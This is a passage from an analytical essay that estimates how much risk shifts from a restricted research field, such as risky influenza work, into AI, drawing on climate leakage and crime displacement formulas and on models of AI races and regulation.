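| Share entering AI, *d* | Moves between closely related topics | Guess, probably small |
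| Hazard of extra AI work, *h*ⱼ | Scenarios and expert opinion | Guess |
| Existing effort, *E*ⱼ | Staff and spending | Countable, once people agree on a unit |
| Effect of scrutiny, Δ*h*ⱼ | Models of particular safety measures | Guess for AI |

### Marginal and average hazard

A field's average hazard is its total hazard divided by its total effort, while its marginal hazard is the hazard added by one more unit of effort. The formula should use the marginal hazard for people who move into AI and the average hazard for scrutiny, because a new rule affects the people already in the field. The banned research may be far more hazardous than the average for biology, since a sensible ban covers the most dangerous experiments.

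*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI companies and assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed of progress. In the model, companies have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe if they put 0.06% of their computing power into research, a 75% chance if they put in 50%, and an 81% chance if they put in 95%. Once companies are moving that fast, an extra unit of effort adds much less danger than the average unit. Displaced biologists would probably add even less, because most of them would be new to AI.

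A new competitor could be more dangerous than new staff at an existing company. In the same model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 75% with three, because each races harder when it has more rivals. These numbers come from a scenario, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size. Better measurements are scarce, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that most research on AI models that anyone can download did not evaluate their marginal risk.

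### Models of leakage from other fields

The closest published formula comes from climate economics. If one European country closes its coal plants, it may import coal power from a neighbour. Under a fixed limit on total emissions, the permits it no longer needs also let somebody else pollute more, which economists call the waterbed effect. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, studied how the two problems combine. If leakage is *L* and the waterbed effect is *W*, the share of the original cut that survives is

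(1 − *L*)(1 − *W*).

The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's summary, *Has Europe’s Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country’s Ability to Reduce Emissions?*, gives an example in which a country cuts 100 tons of emissions. If a third of the cut leaks and the waterbed effect is one half, total emissions fall by only 33 tons. The leakage rate already allows for dirtier production abroad, so it corresponds to *mL* in the formula for research. Estimates of this rate include 0.50 for a Dutch tax on air travel, 0.55 for Germany's exit from coal and 0.85 for a Dutch minimum carbon price.

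Leakage can also make a policy increase the harm it was meant to reduce. Meredith Fowlie's *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (2009) shows that total emissions can rise if unregulated producers are dirtier than regulated ones. Fowlie also simulated carbon rules for California's electricity. Rules that exempted suppliers in other states achieved about a third of the reduction from complete regulation, at more than twice the cost per ton.

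Calculating the net effect of restricting a research field requires a separate hazard estimate for each field that researchers might move to, because a year of work on chatbots and a year on influenza can do very different amounts of harm. Climate economists don't need separate estimates when emissions shift between industries, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever industry emits it.

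Criminologists study displacement when police concentrate on one neighbourhood and burglars move to the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient to measure it. The version in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* is

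(*D*₂/*C*₂ − *D*₁/*C*₁) / (*R*₂/*C*₂ − *R*₁/*C*₁),

where *R* is crime in the target area, *D* is crime in the surrounding area and *C* is crime in a comparison area, before (1) and after (2) the police act. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, rise from 50 to 62 around it and stay at 200 in the comparison area. The quotient is −0.3, so three-tenths of the reduction reappeared nearby. Below −1, displacement has erased the gain, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. A positive quotient means that crime fell in the surrounding area too, much as scrutiny of one technology can spread to another.

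An economist could use the same quotient for a ban on virology, with AI as the surrounding area and an unrestricted branch of biology for comparison. But ten extra teams would be too few to detect among 100,000 in a rapidly growing field. The quotient also counts every burglary equally, so it would ignore any difference in hazard between virology and AI. If virology lost 100 units and AI gained ten, the quotient would be about −0.1, which looks like success. Yet the ban would have achieved nothing if AI work was 5.5 times as hazardous and 30% of the virology had leaked.

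*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries developing AI, where the follower is less safe than the leader. The leader can limit the monthly risk its developers take. When the model leaves out the follower, this limit lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when the model includes a follower that keeps racing, the limit raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up.

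A different rule works much better in the same model. If the leader puts 5% of its computing power into making AI more capable and 25% into safety throughout, the chance of catastrophe somewhere falls to 41%, assuming the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's development stays dangerous after that, the figure is 86%, compared with 99% if both race. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, but the contrast between the two rules is a good reason to test a restriction's design before assuming that any slowdown helps.

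### Designing a restriction

A government can reduce leakage by restricting whatever poses the danger, rather than one method. If it restricts only one method, people who want the same result may use another, as navies did when treaties limited their battleships. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan to ban AI training above a certain amount of computing power. The plan also has to restrict research that would undermine that threshold, including work on training AI across scattered computers. Closing each loophole this way may also restrict more research that is harmless.

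Lipsitch and Galvani offer a danger-based definition for biology. They would apply extra checks to microbes that spread efficiently between people, cause serious disease, meet little existing immunity and differ genetically from those in circulation. Studies of natural viruses would be exempt. The drawback is that somebody has to judge the danger in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) acknowledges this problem for AI, since a regulator may have to assess a model's capabilities before knowing whether the rule applies to it. A sensible compromise is to select projects for closer inspection by a simple measure, such as computing power, and forbid only those that prove too dangerous.

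Funding a safer substitute on the day the ban begins gives researchers less reason to evade it. If this cut leakage from 30% to 20% in the worked example, the ban would remove 70 units of risk instead of 55. That 15-unit gain is larger than the gain from keeping all ten displaced units out of AI, if AI work has a hazard of 1. Climate policy offers some support for this approach, since subsidies for renewable power in Germany had an estimated leakage rate of −0.50 because cheap clean electricity also replaced fossil fuel power from abroad.

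For influenza, Lipsitch and Galvani list many alternatives to making new pandemic viruses, such as experiments on single proteins, viruses that cannot reproduce, and seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity. They expect these alternatives to be typically cheaper, but accept that fully understanding transmission eventually requires intact viruses, so the alternatives cannot answer every question. Some of them are computer models, so funding them would move some effort towards AI for biology.

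Coordination between countries can reduce leakage directly. If more countries joined the Dutch minimum carbon price, its estimated leakage would fall from 0.85 to 0.61. In Gan's model of competing companies, a company that acts alone in cutting its research share to 0.06% achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all of them. Some coordination may happen without a treaty, since companies sometimes follow European or Californian rules elsewhere too. *Frontier AI Regulation* mentions this possibility but warns that companies may move to countries with less burdensome rules.

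An international agreement takes time to negotiate and money to monitor. Chips continue to accumulate during a pause in AI development, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can catch up and the less time its rival has to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates that both countries would have reason to keep an agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. While a government waits for such a treaty, the dangerous work remains legal.

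Research that remains legal after a ban should still be supervised. Suppose biology still has 1,000 units of permitted work with a hazard of 1 each. If inspectors lose interest after the ban and that hazard rises by 5.5%, the whole gain of 55 units disappears.

Continued monitoring can substantially reduce the risk of an outbreak. Cohen and colleagues simulated a laboratory in which one worker caught a virus resembling the original strain of Covid-19. Without routine testing, the chance of an outbreak of at least 50 infections was 42%. Weekly tests reduced it to between 20% and 30%, depending on how accurate they were and how quickly infected workers isolated. Testing costs money and staff time. The simulation also assumed no false positives, which in practice would send healthy people home.

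Few biosafety officers could judge a training run, so AI needs its own inspectors, and governments would have to pay for two groups of specialists. Better safety can also encourage companies to go faster. In Gan's model of competing companies, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their original pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. The formula leaves out this response because it treats the effort already in AI as fixed.

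### Lost benefits

The formula also leaves out what the banned research would have achieved. Clancy's estimates of the benefits are averages for all of science, so they are a poor guide to the value of a particular experiment. A restriction broad enough to slow economic growth could increase risk later. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer, so slower growth can leave them in danger for longer.

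Lipsitch and Galvani, who opposed the disputed influenza experiments, thought the help the experiments promised with vaccines and surveillance was speculative. They pointed out that most bird flu sequences were over eight months old when they became public, which was probably too late for a warning. The effect of a mutation also depends on the rest of the virus. When researchers put mutations from the engineered strains into newer bird viruses, the viruses did not bind well to human cells.

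In the worked example, the ban stops 70 units of research and prevents 55 units of harm. If the original 100 units carried 800,000 expected deaths, the ban saves 440,000 lives on average. It would be a mistake only if the research it stopped would have saved more than about 6,300 people per unit. Fouchier's estimate of the danger is so low that, under it, almost any benefit from the research would make the ban a mistake.
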